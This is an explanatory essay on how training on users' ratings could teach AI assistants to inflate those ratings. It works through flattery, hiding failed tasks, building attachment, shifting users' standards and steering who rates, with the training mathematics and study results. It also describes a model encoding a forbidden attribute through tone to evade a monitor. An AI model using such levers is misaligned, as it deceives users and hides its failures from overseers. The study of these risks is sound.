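# Which ways of inflating users' ratings an AI assistant could learn from training

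## The levers, and how a rating becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write text one word fragment at a time. Companies first train these models on huge amounts of existing text, then adjust them using feedback on their replies. This feedback comes from paid reviewers, automatic checks and, increasingly, the people who use the product, who give it for free and know best what they wanted. But users can rate an assistant highly for reasons other than the help it gave them.

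Dana, an invented user, relies on an assistant every day in March. It helps her with job applications and a dispute with her landlord, and on bad evenings she just talks to it. On the first of April the company asks her one question: "Was relying on this assistant good for you?" She taps yes. Her answer is used in the next round of training, which makes the assistant slightly more likely to do with other people what it did with Dana in March.

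Dana's answer is a retrospective rating, a judgement a user gives after an interaction or a period of use has ended. Most feedback for training arrives earlier, during a conversation or straight after it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, object that users have not yet acted on the advice or checked it by then. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after the chat and again later, for example when a booking confirmation arrives by email. The extension records the ratings but does not use them for training. Companies have also shown interest in the longer term. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promises better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models accepts reliance on the assistant that the user "would endorse on reflection".

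### From conversation to rating

Rating is optional, and most people don't bother. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes across 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns. Hong and colleagues point out that pressing a button does almost nothing for the user's task. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that contented users may simply leave.

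The ratings used in training therefore come from a small share of users and moments, which may not be representative. Dana's survey has a similar problem, because someone who gave up on the assistant in the second week of March may never see the question.

Users' behaviour can fill some of the gap. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried predicting whether a user would write again within ten minutes, alongside emoji reactions and written comments. Han and colleagues mention tracking whether a user comes back the next day. Such records are plentiful but hard to interpret, since a user might share a reply because it was good or because it was absurd. An endorsement signal is any record that a company uses in training as a sign that a user approves of their use of the assistant, such as a thumbs-up or Dana's yes.

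### From rating to reward

Training needs a reward, a number that scores what the model did. The simplest source is the user's rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use simulated users' ratings this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They label whole conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down and train on the labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which does not need pairs of replies to the same prompt.

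The alternative is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict ratings. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million replies in real traffic. Each example held a reply, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the examples to 10%. A small language model then learned to output the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no user has read.

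Surveys can go through the same process. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and in 2021 it described a model that predicts the answers everyone else would have given. The company keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. An assistant company could do the same with the question Dana answered, and her yes would then influence the answers predicted for people who never responded. Any mistake in what the reward model learns from her answer would spread to those predictions too.

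User ratings are rarely the only training signal, so their effect on the assistant depends partly on the signals that counteract them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and notes that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, as judged by trained annotators, a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts.

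### From reward to a changed policy

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to rewards, and describes the model as a set of probabilities over replies. If Dana asks for a cover letter, each of an enormous number of possible letters has some chance of appearing, and some are more likely than others. The model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those chances.

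Training changes the parameters with the help of a gradient. A gradient has one entry for each parameter, and together the entries give the direction in which a small change to all of them would increase some quantity fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the basic update as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

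Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $s$ for the conversation so far, $a$ for the reply, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability the policy gives to that reply. The part beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the reply more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the reply was. The update makes the reply more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

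In practice, "good" usually means better than the alternatives. Suppose Dana asks whether her letter to the landlord is ready to send, the policy drafts four answers, and the reward model scores them 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. One common method compares each score with the average of the other three, which puts the first answer about 0.27 ahead, the second level, and the last two about 0.13 behind. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The calculation uses the scores but not the reasons for them, so if the first answer scored well because it opened with "What a strong, clear letter", both that opening and the rest of the text become more likely.

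Developers repeat this over many thousands of prompts, and many add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Two quantities strongly affect the result. The base rate is how often the model produces a behaviour before training on ratings. It matters because a reply that never appears can't be rewarded. The reward gap is the difference in average reward between replies with the behaviour and replies without it. Roughly, a behaviour that occasionally appears before training will spread if replies containing it get higher rewards.

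When a rating covers a single reply, it is clear which text the reward belongs to. Dana's yes covers a month, perhaps several hundred messages, and doesn't show which of them led to it. Working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a later reward is called credit assignment. Common training methods barely attempt it within a reply, and give every word fragment the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, explains that in a long task, dozens of correct steps can receive the same penalty as one bad step on the third turn. Similarly, crediting all of March with Dana's yes would reward both the sound advice about the lease and the flattery around it.

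### Ten levers

A high rating is meant to show that the assistant helped, but Williams and colleagues list several reasons why it may not. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate the assistant's behaviour before its consequences occur, and they cannot see everything it did. Some may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

A rating-inflation lever, or lever, is something an assistant does that raises a user's rating without raising the real value of the help by as much. The difference between a lever and real help is therefore one of degree. On the evening after a rejection, a kind reply is part of what Dana needs, so a yes that reflects it is accurate. After a botched salary calculation, the same kind words raise the rating without correcting the result. Much behaviour falls between these cases, and because no scale measures ratings and value in the same units, deciding whether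 something is a lever often takes judgement.

The ten levers below fall into three classes. A single-reply lever works within one message. A sequence lever works only through several coordinated messages or sessions. A process lever acts on the rating procedure by influencing who rates or when.

| Class | Lever | What the assistant does | Example from Dana's month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reply | Agreement and praise | Sides with the user, or compliments them, beyond what the facts support | Declares the landlord plainly in the wrong, though the lease is unclear |
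| Single-reply | Warm ending | Closes on affection or good wishes | Ends a thin answer with "I'm rooting for you!" |
| Single-reply | Visible effort | Puts work on display whether or not it improved the result | Announces twelve checked sources above an answer that needed one |
| Single-reply | Hidden failure | Conceals an error or presents unfinished work as done | Confirms a job application although the upload failed |
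| Single-reply | Reminders of past help | Brings up earlier successes unasked | "Remember how we rescued your CV last week?" |
| Sequence | Lowered expectations | Predicts a poor result so that an ordinary one pleases | Warns for days that deposits never come back, then helps recover the usual share |
| Sequence | Elicited commitment | Gets the user to say they benefited before the company asks | Has Dana name, every Friday, one thing that went better thanks to their chats |
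| Sequence | Attachment | Builds a bond that makes a low rating feel disloyal | Becomes, over the weeks, the one who "really gets" Dana |
| Sequence | Shifted standard | Changes what the user counts as good help | Leads Dana to value feeling heard above getting interviews |
| Process | Steering who rates and when | Influences which users answer, or at what moment | Suggests leaving feedback on the day of a job offer, never after a bad session |

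Several of these levers also have legitimate uses. *MemUse* (2026) examines callbacks, which are references to earlier conversations that an assistant makes without any cue from the user. A callback can save Dana from explaining her lease again, but it becomes a lever when it mainly serves to remind her of the assistant's successes. Lowering her expectations is likewise honest if deposits really are hard to recover.

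Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people go on to use them for long periods. A user's attachment to a model might take weeks to form and still grow out of small habits of the model that were each rewarded within a single conversation. Training on a survey at the end of the month would also reward the attachment as a whole.

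The shifted standard can inflate Dana's rating even when she is sincere. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how much a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at the time of evaluation. If a month with the assistant has changed Dana's preferences, she judges the month by a standard that the month produced. A record from February of what she hoped to get would give the company a second standard for comparison, though her change of mind might also be a real improvement.

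An assistant can also target any of these levers, using it only with the users on whom it works. Flattering everybody will irritate some users and lower their ratings, so an assistant gains more by flattering only those who respond well to it. Training can produce this targeting without any special mechanism, because a policy's probabilities already depend on the conversation so far. If the users who reward flattery also write differently from other users, training can teach the policy to flatter people who write that way.

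### What is in question

The classes describe how a lever works, not what a model needs in order to acquire it. "If this helped, tap the heart" acts on the rating process and takes only one sentence. In the example with the four drafts, praise became more common without the model representing a rating at all. Elicited commitment, where the model asks users what went well, looks more like strategy. A person who did it on purpose would have to know that a survey was coming and prepare for it weeks ahead. A model that did so would be planning, which means choosing a message now for its effect on a later step that it has represented. It would also need some situational awareness, meaning knowledge that someone is training, testing or rating it and of how they do so. But the habit of asking could also spread by accident, if users who heard the question gave higher ratings later. This leaves open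 which of the ten levers ordinary training on late and noisy ratings can produce without any planning.

The other question is whether those easily learned levers are also the hardest for a monitor to notice. A monitor is a person or program, other than the user giving the ratings, that checks the assistant's behaviour. Dana cannot see that her application never went through, but a program with access to the upload log could quickly find out. Excessive praise is visible in the transcript, but each instance may pass for good manners. When the lever is a shifted standard, a monitor could read every message from March and find none that looks wrong.

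## When training on ratings makes a behaviour more common

In the example with Dana's letter, a single update on one prompt made praise more common because the draft that contained it scored well. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the effect of many thousands of such updates. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. Its proof covers anything that can be measured in a single reply, not only sycophancy, so it applies to all five single-reply levers.

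### The covariance condition

A number $\beta$, the optimisation pressure, sets how much the reward counts against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that balances the two perfectly has a known form:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training on ratings, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for reply $a$ in conversation $s$. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over replies from $\pi_0$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

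Now let $b$ equal 1 for a reply that praises the user and 0 for any other reply, so that the average of $b$ is the share of replies with praise. After training, this share equals the starting model's average of $b\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old share gives the central result:

$$E_\beta[b] - E_0[b] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(b,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Training makes praise more common exactly when praise has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$, the exponentially weighted reward, meaning that the two tend to be high together among the replies the model gave before training.

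For a behaviour that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$E_\beta[b] - E_0[b] = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over replies with the behaviour, and $m_0$ is the same average over replies without it. The behaviour becomes more common if $m_1 - m_0$ is positive and less common if it is negative. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the size of the change. It is largest when half of the replies have the behaviour and close to zero when almost none or almost all do.

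When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the reward gap, and only average rewards matter.

Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample that, under strong pressure, exceptional replies can matter more than average scores. Suppose every reply that sides with Dana against her landlord scores 1. Replies that challenge her score 0, except for one in a hundred that finds the decisive clause in the lease and scores 10. Siding with her scores higher on average (1 against 0.1), so weak pressure makes it more common. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.4, the rare excellent replies outweigh that difference, and training makes siding with her less common. Strong pressure can likewise make flattery more common despite a lower average score, if a few flattering replies score extremely well.

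### A worked example

Suppose all replies with praise get the same reward, and all replies without it get a reward lower by $\delta$. Training then multiplies the odds of praise, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\beta\delta}$. With $\beta = 10$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Base rate | Share of replies after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
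| One in a million | Seven in a million |

A habit that appears in one reply out of ten comes to appear in almost half of them, while a very rare one stays very rare. (The weak-pressure approximation would put the 1% case at only 3%, so it is already inaccurate when $\beta\delta$ is 2.) With the same reward gap, $\beta$ would have to be about 69 for the one-in-a-million behaviour to appear in half of all replies. Any behaviour with a larger reward gap and a higher base rate would have dominated the policy long before $\beta$ got that high.

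Companies can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model drafts $N$ replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result:

$$E_N[b] - E_0[b] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(b,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the given reply. A larger $N$ gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, so selection favours behaviours that are over-represented among them. Selection can make a behaviour at most $N$ times as common, so choosing among 16 drafts can raise its frequency from one in a million to at most 16 in a million.

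### Measured reward gaps

The theory doesn't establish whether levers earn more reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this for agreeing with the user, using factual questions on which the user leans towards a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

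Agreement scored higher on average than the correction for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The figure was similar for three reward models, the largest of which had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The correction scored higher on most questions, and the theory implies that training would make agreement rarer on those questions.

To check that implication, the researchers sorted the questions by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection to replies from a different model. As $N$ grew, the selected replies endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions with a positive gap and less often on the others. A lever with no average reward gap across all users might therefore still become more common, if the model learns to use it on the users for whom the gap is positive.

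The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore be a reward for sounding encouraging. This is a real problem for a study of agreement, but it matters less for the broader question of how an assistant could inflate its ratings, because an encouraging tone can do that too.

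*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of people's preferences between replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate and part of good help, rather than a way to inflate ratings.

Both results may understate the gap in users' own ratings, because annotators often judge conversations that other people wrote. Dana, however, rates replies about her own landlord, and if she is wrong about the lease, a reply that shares her mistake will look correct to her. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply.

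### What happens to rare behaviours in practice

The covariance formula describes the end point of an ideal process that takes every possible reply into account, however unlikely. Real training uses only the replies the model happens to write, so rare behaviours are harder to learn than the formula implies.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time learned to produce it almost always, though only after 40 steps without visible progress. One that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that started at 0.3% barely improved. Models that never produced the line before training did not learn it. The starting rate mattered, not only the choice of model. When the researchers first taught the two weaker models the line,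 raising their base rates to 14% and 8%, the same training took both above 90%.

The outcome changed when the reward also gave partial credit for text that resembled the line, and the model that started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Users' ratings may often work like this. A slightly flattering reply can get slightly more approval, so training could gradually turn mild politeness into lavish praise. A request to "tap the heart" has fewer partial versions that would raise ratings at all.

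Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that training can make a rare behaviour rarer even when it is the better choice. They trained small models on a text game with a locked chest. The key usually works, but after it has failed twice, the player should switch to the other tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how often this switch appeared in the games used for initial training. When it appeared in one in 23 of these decisions, nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training kept rewarding the key, and reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

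Reinforcement learning of this kind compares a group of attempts at the same problem, as in the example with Dana's four drafts. The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which the researchers could count before training. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch, and with about 80 it had a 90% chance. Whether a switch was too rare to learn therefore depended on the amount of training. With four to eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and these very small models. A behaviour that only slightly raises a noisy rating would probably need many more groups.

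A low base rate also slows learning down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, borrows an equation from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx c\, g\, p(1-p)$$

$L$ is the log odds of a behaviour, $t$ is training time, and $g$ is the behaviour's reward gap relative to the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt. The team fitted the constant $c$ on a single run. If $g$ stays the same, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of replies takes about 76 times as long to reach half of all replies as one that starts in 10%.

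Reflection used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 training runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions that used only the best reward the model could reach in several attempts. Because this test was about rewards, it supports the equation for behaviours only indirectly. Reflection also used the behaviour equation to forecast whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, and changed the reward to suppress some of them, such as unnecessary formatting.

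### How many ratings it takes

So far we have assumed that the reward gap is known. In practice, the gap is hard to detect because ratings also depend on the user's mood, the difficulty of the task and many other factors. A textbook sample-size formula gives a rough idea of how many ratings are needed to distinguish a lever's effect from chance, though none of these works applies it to levers.

Suppose that users rate $n$ conversations of one reply each, and that a share $p$ of the replies contains the lever. Ratings vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, whether or not the lever is there. The difference between the average ratings of the two groups then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 2.8 squared is 7.84,

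$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

The table uses $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so the lever raises ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation. The last column assumes that users rate 2% of conversations, which is higher than most of the response rates reported above.

| Base rate of the lever | Rated conversations needed | All conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 | 109,000 |
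| 1% | 20,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 196,000 | 9.8 million |
| One in a million | 196 million | 9.8 billion |

A popular assistant could have ten million conversations in a day, so low response rates alone would not stop it from learning a behaviour that appears in one reply in a thousand. A small company with a few thousand users might never collect enough data. The size of the effect, $\delta$, matters even more than the base rate, because halving it quadruples the number of ratings needed. With a million rated replies, as many as Han and colleagues used for their reward model, a behaviour with an effect of size $\delta$ would be detectable down to about one reply in 5,000.

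More ratings don't help if they are unrepresentative. If users annoyed by flattery close the app without rating, a larger sample makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't correct its bias.

The formula is only a guide, partly because training changes the policy without a significance test. Every rating has some effect, and a real reward gap pushes in a consistent direction long before it could pass one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses yes-or-no rewards that are often wrong. In its theory, the outcome depends on how much more often good answers receive the reward than bad ones. As long as the difference is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. In the paper's experiments with a model that writes Python code, the predicted reversal occurred when the difference became negative. If we compare answers with and without the lever, instead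 of good and bad answers, the difference is the lever's reward gap. A lever that raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 52% would then spread if training went on long enough and nothing counteracted it.

Noise in the ratings also changes the policy in ways unrelated to any reward gap. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a completely uninformative reward pushes the policy in no particular direction. Clay and colleagues used random numbers as rewards and found that the effect depended on the prompts. Training on 10,000 varied prompts made an OLMo 3 model's output more and more random until its test scores collapsed. Training on 100 maths problems made the model slightly more certain, and its score on a school maths test fell from 86% to about 32%, though it mostly kept its other abilities. The researchers attribute the second result to repetition, which drives the model towards the answers it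 already favours. By the same reasoning, noisy ratings from a narrow set of conversations could entrench a lever that is already common, even if it has no reward gap.

### Learning a lever through its relatives

The sample-size formula also treats each behaviour as separate, although all of a model's behaviours depend on the same parameters. In one run of the chest game, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine kinds of obstacle during training. Its probability of switching tools for that kind still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to change tools after a failure. Reflection saw Beam begin to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations after some of its training tasks required it to ask the user for missing information. A rare way of inflating ratings might also become more common if it is similar enough to a common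 behaviour that users reward.

The link between ratings and a behaviour can be hard to see in the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only 11 of these pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. In about half of the pairs, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Training on them with the labels swapped, so that the small model's replies counted as preferred, produced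 a rate of 0.6%.

A developer who searched those pairs for examples of giving in would have found none to remove. It is less clear how far the result extends to users' ratings. Each pair contrasted two different models, so the same differences recurred throughout the data, while ratings of a single assistant compare its replies with one another. The effect would be more likely if users were choosing between replies from two models.

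### Three conditions for learning a lever

These results suggest that ordinary training on ratings can teach an assistant a lever under three conditions:

1. The model already produces the lever, or a close relative of it, often enough for training to reward it.
2. Replies with the lever earn more reward on average than replies without it, at least in some kinds of conversation that the model can tell apart.
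3. The ratings are numerous enough for this difference to stand out from the noise.

A warm ending probably meets the first condition easily, since assistants already close many replies with good wishes. How often an assistant can hide a failure is limited by how often it fails. If 2% of Dana's uploads fail and the model reports one in ten of those failures as a success, the base rate is 0.2% across all uploads but 10% across failed ones. If the model can recognise a failure, the 10% rate is the one that matters, and about 2,200 rated failures would be enough under the assumptions above.

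The second condition concerns the whole reward, not just the part that comes from users. If predicted ratings have a weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 in those ratings adds only 0.02 to the total, and a modest penalty from an accuracy check could cancel it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false views. In the simple case of the worked example, this penalty equals the reward gap. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognise the behaviour during training, and they warn that the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors.

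None of the three conditions requires the model to plan or to know that anyone is rating it. They assume that each rating is for a single reply, but Dana's "yes" covered a month of replies.

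## Late ratings and levers that take several steps

Dana may have had 50 conversations with the assistant in March, and common training methods credit all of them alike with her yes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, write this kind of update as a product:

$$g = R\,(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K)$$

Here $R$ is the final reward, and $s_k$ is the change in the parameters that would make the assistant's words at step $k$ more likely. They treat each word fragment as a step, but a step can equally be a whole conversation. They trace the noise in $g$ to two causes. The sum varies more as $K$ grows, like a random walk, and a reward that arrives only at the end scales every $s_k$ by the same amount, whatever step $k$ contributed.

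The credit for a compliment on 12 March therefore also reflects the failed upload on the 20th and Dana's mood when the survey arrived. These influences have no consistent connection with compliments, so they average out, but that can take a lot of users.

### Fifty conversations, one rating

Suppose a lever adds $\delta/K$ to the monthly rating for each conversation in which it appears, so that using it in all $K$ conversations adds $\delta$. Users who happened to meet the lever more often will then give slightly higher ratings. Compared with the earlier sample-size formula for single conversations, two things change. Each rated month contains $K$ chances to use the lever instead of one, which divides the number of ratings needed by $K$. But each use has an effect $K$ times smaller, which multiplies the number by $K^2$. Together:

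$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}\cdot K$$

With a base rate of 10%, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, training needed about 2,200 ratings when each covered one conversation. When each rating covers a month of 50 conversations, training needs about 109,000 ratings. If 2% of users answer the survey, the company has to send it about 5.4 million times. An assistant with 100 million users could collect the 109,000 ratings in a month, while one with 100,000 users would need more than four years.

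The result is the same if only one of the 50 conversations, say the last, affects the rating, as long as the model can't tell which one it is. If the model can tell, perhaps because its instructions include the date, the requirement falls back to about 2,200 rated months. Training could then produce an assistant that is warmest just before the survey. A correlation between the date and the reward would be enough to cause this, though it would look like careful timing.

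These figures assume that the conversations don't influence one another. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) analyses agents whose early actions change what happens later. The same action can then lead to very different final rewards, and the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A month of conversations probably falls between these two cases, since Dana's landlord dispute continues across many of them but her cover letters mostly don't.

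Better statistics can recover some of the loss. In experiments on maths problems and tasks with tools, Li and colleagues compared each reward with a weighted average of the rewards for other attempts. The weights depended on how much each attempt had already contributed to the noise. Groups of four attempts then worked as well as groups of 32 usually do. Methods like this let a model learn every lever from fewer attempts, but they don't show which conversation led Dana to say yes.

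### Acts that pay only together

To raise ratings by lowering expectations, the assistant must do at least two things. It first warns Dana that deposits hardly ever come back, and later presents the return of the usual share as a triumph. Suppose each act occurs in 10% of rated months, independently of the other, and the rating rises by 0.2 only when both occur. Only one warning in ten is then followed by the second act, so the average reward gap for the warning is 0.02. The number of ratings needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one-tenth as large requires 100 times the data, or about 218,000 rated months. A third necessary act, also at 10%, would shrink the gap to 0.002 and multiply the requirement by 100 again, to almost 22 million.

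The lever is easier to learn if the model can see the earlier act. If the warning is still in the conversation or in the assistant's stored memory, training can make the triumph more common specifically for users who have had the warning. The reward gap for these users is the full 0.2, and they make up a tenth of all users, so about 22,000 rated months are enough. Once the model has learned to follow the warning reliably with the triumph, giving the warning raises the reward by almost 0.2, and the model can learn to give it as easily as it would learn a single act.

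| Situation | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| One act, one rating per conversation | 2,200 |
| One act, one rating per 50 conversations | 109,000 |
| Two acts that pay only together: the second, if the model can see the first | 22,000 |
| Two acts that pay only together: either act on its own | 218,000 |
| Three acts that pay only together: the last, if the model can see the others | 218,000 |
| Three acts that pay only together: any act on its own | 22 million |

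*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) derives a related result for tasks in which a good early choice helps only if everything afterwards goes right. If that happens with probability $P$, the number of attempts needed to estimate the choice's value grows as $1/P$. Judging the warning on its own takes more attempts, and their number grows as $1/P^2$, because users' ratings vary for many reasons whether or not the sequence is complete. In Li's setting, most attempts return nothing when success is rare, so their returns vary little.

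The back-to-front route is also fragile. A gloomy warning may annoy people, and if that alone lowers the rating by just 0.02, it cancels the warning's average gain. If the drop is larger, training makes the warning rarer, as it did with the hammer in the chest game. The sequence then disappears unless the second act becomes common soon enough for the warning to raise ratings on average. More data doesn't help, because early in training the warning really does lower the average rating.

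### Sequences that pay at every step

Attachment may be different, because it can grow out of small habits that are each rewarded on their own. The assistant could raise Dana's rating that evening by asking about her sister by name, remembering her interview, or saying it had "missed" their chats. Training can reinforce these habits one at a time, whereas a sequence that is rewarded only when complete can be learned only if the model already produces the whole sequence often enough.

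A model could produce the whole sequence by planning or by imitating a script. Novels and sales manuals are full of dire warnings followed by rescues, and a model that has read them may follow one act with the other without representing why. The two acts are then no longer independent. If a warning appears in 10% of months and a triumph always follows it, the pair is as easy to learn as a single act, and about 2,200 rated months suffice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *MONA* about long-range behaviour more generally, noting that models trained only to predict the next word fragment still write coherent paragraphs.

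Experiments at Google DeepMind also include a coordinated strategy that developed from an uncoordinated one. A Gemini model first summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone instead. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

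To test whether the two steps were working together, the researchers had an untrained copy of the model make the final decision from the summaries. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the trained model. A slanted summary sways any reader, so the first step was rewarded without help from the second, and the strategy needed hardly any coordination at this stage. Later, the trained model decided much better than the copy because it had learned to interpret the slant in its own summaries.

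In another of Farquhar and colleagues' environments, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. They often tried this, sometimes by hinting at their limits in messages, and their rewards jumped when it worked, but each time they drifted back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect the cause was the learning setup, in which both agents were changing at once over long episodes. The result is therefore only weak evidence about a single assistant, but it does show that agents can find a profitable joint strategy, be rewarded for it and still stop using it.

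The levers that take several steps therefore differ in how hard they are to learn. Building attachment looks learnable, and so does shifting the user's standard, if messages that praise "feeling heard" are pleasant in themselves. How easily an assistant learns to elicit commitment depends on whether users enjoy the Friday question or find it a chore. Lowering expectations is the hardest to learn, because the first step may lower the rating.

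### Credit for each reply

*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and find it difficult to turn them into frequent training signals. Several methods are designed to do this, mostly to make assistants better at long tasks, but they would also make some levers easier to learn.

The classic solution is a value model, which predicts the final reward from the conversation so far. Each reply is credited with the change in that prediction. If the predicted chance of Dana's yes rises from 60% to 63% after a reply, that reply is credited with 0.03, and a failed upload a week later doesn't change the credit. Li shows that computing each value estimate from the estimate for the next step can remove the $1/P$ factor. However, the estimates need a small relative error, so mistaking a 1% chance for 2%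 is as serious as mistaking 40% for 80%.

With an accurate value model, an assistant could learn even to lower users' expectations, because a warning could earn credit as soon as the predicted rating rose. But Li and colleagues call training value models for language models notoriously difficult. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) adds that early in training their predictions barely track the reward, so subtracting them removes little noise. A value model for Dana's survey would also have to learn from the same scarce monthly answers. It could supplement them with signs the company can observe in every conversation, such as whether a user confides in the assistant. But people with quiet evenings may both confide more and give better ratings, and the model could wrongly credit the assistant's replies for those ratings.

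Other researchers have the environment supply feedback after every turn. In Zhu, Huang and colleagues' *EIBench* (2026), a language model plays an emotional user and keeps one score for how upset the user is and another for how willing they are to engage with the assistant. The final scores determine the conversation's reward. The method then redistributes credit among the replies based on how the scores changed after each one, so a reply that calmed the user gets more credit than one that didn't, but the total stays the same.

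On the resulting scale, 0 means that the user ended up as they began, and 100 means that the conversation reached a realistic good outcome. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-8B, rose from −22.4 to +22.4 when training included feedback for each turn, but only to −4.9 with the final reward alone. The final reward therefore helped, at least over conversations of up to eight turns, but most of the improvement depended on feedback for each turn.

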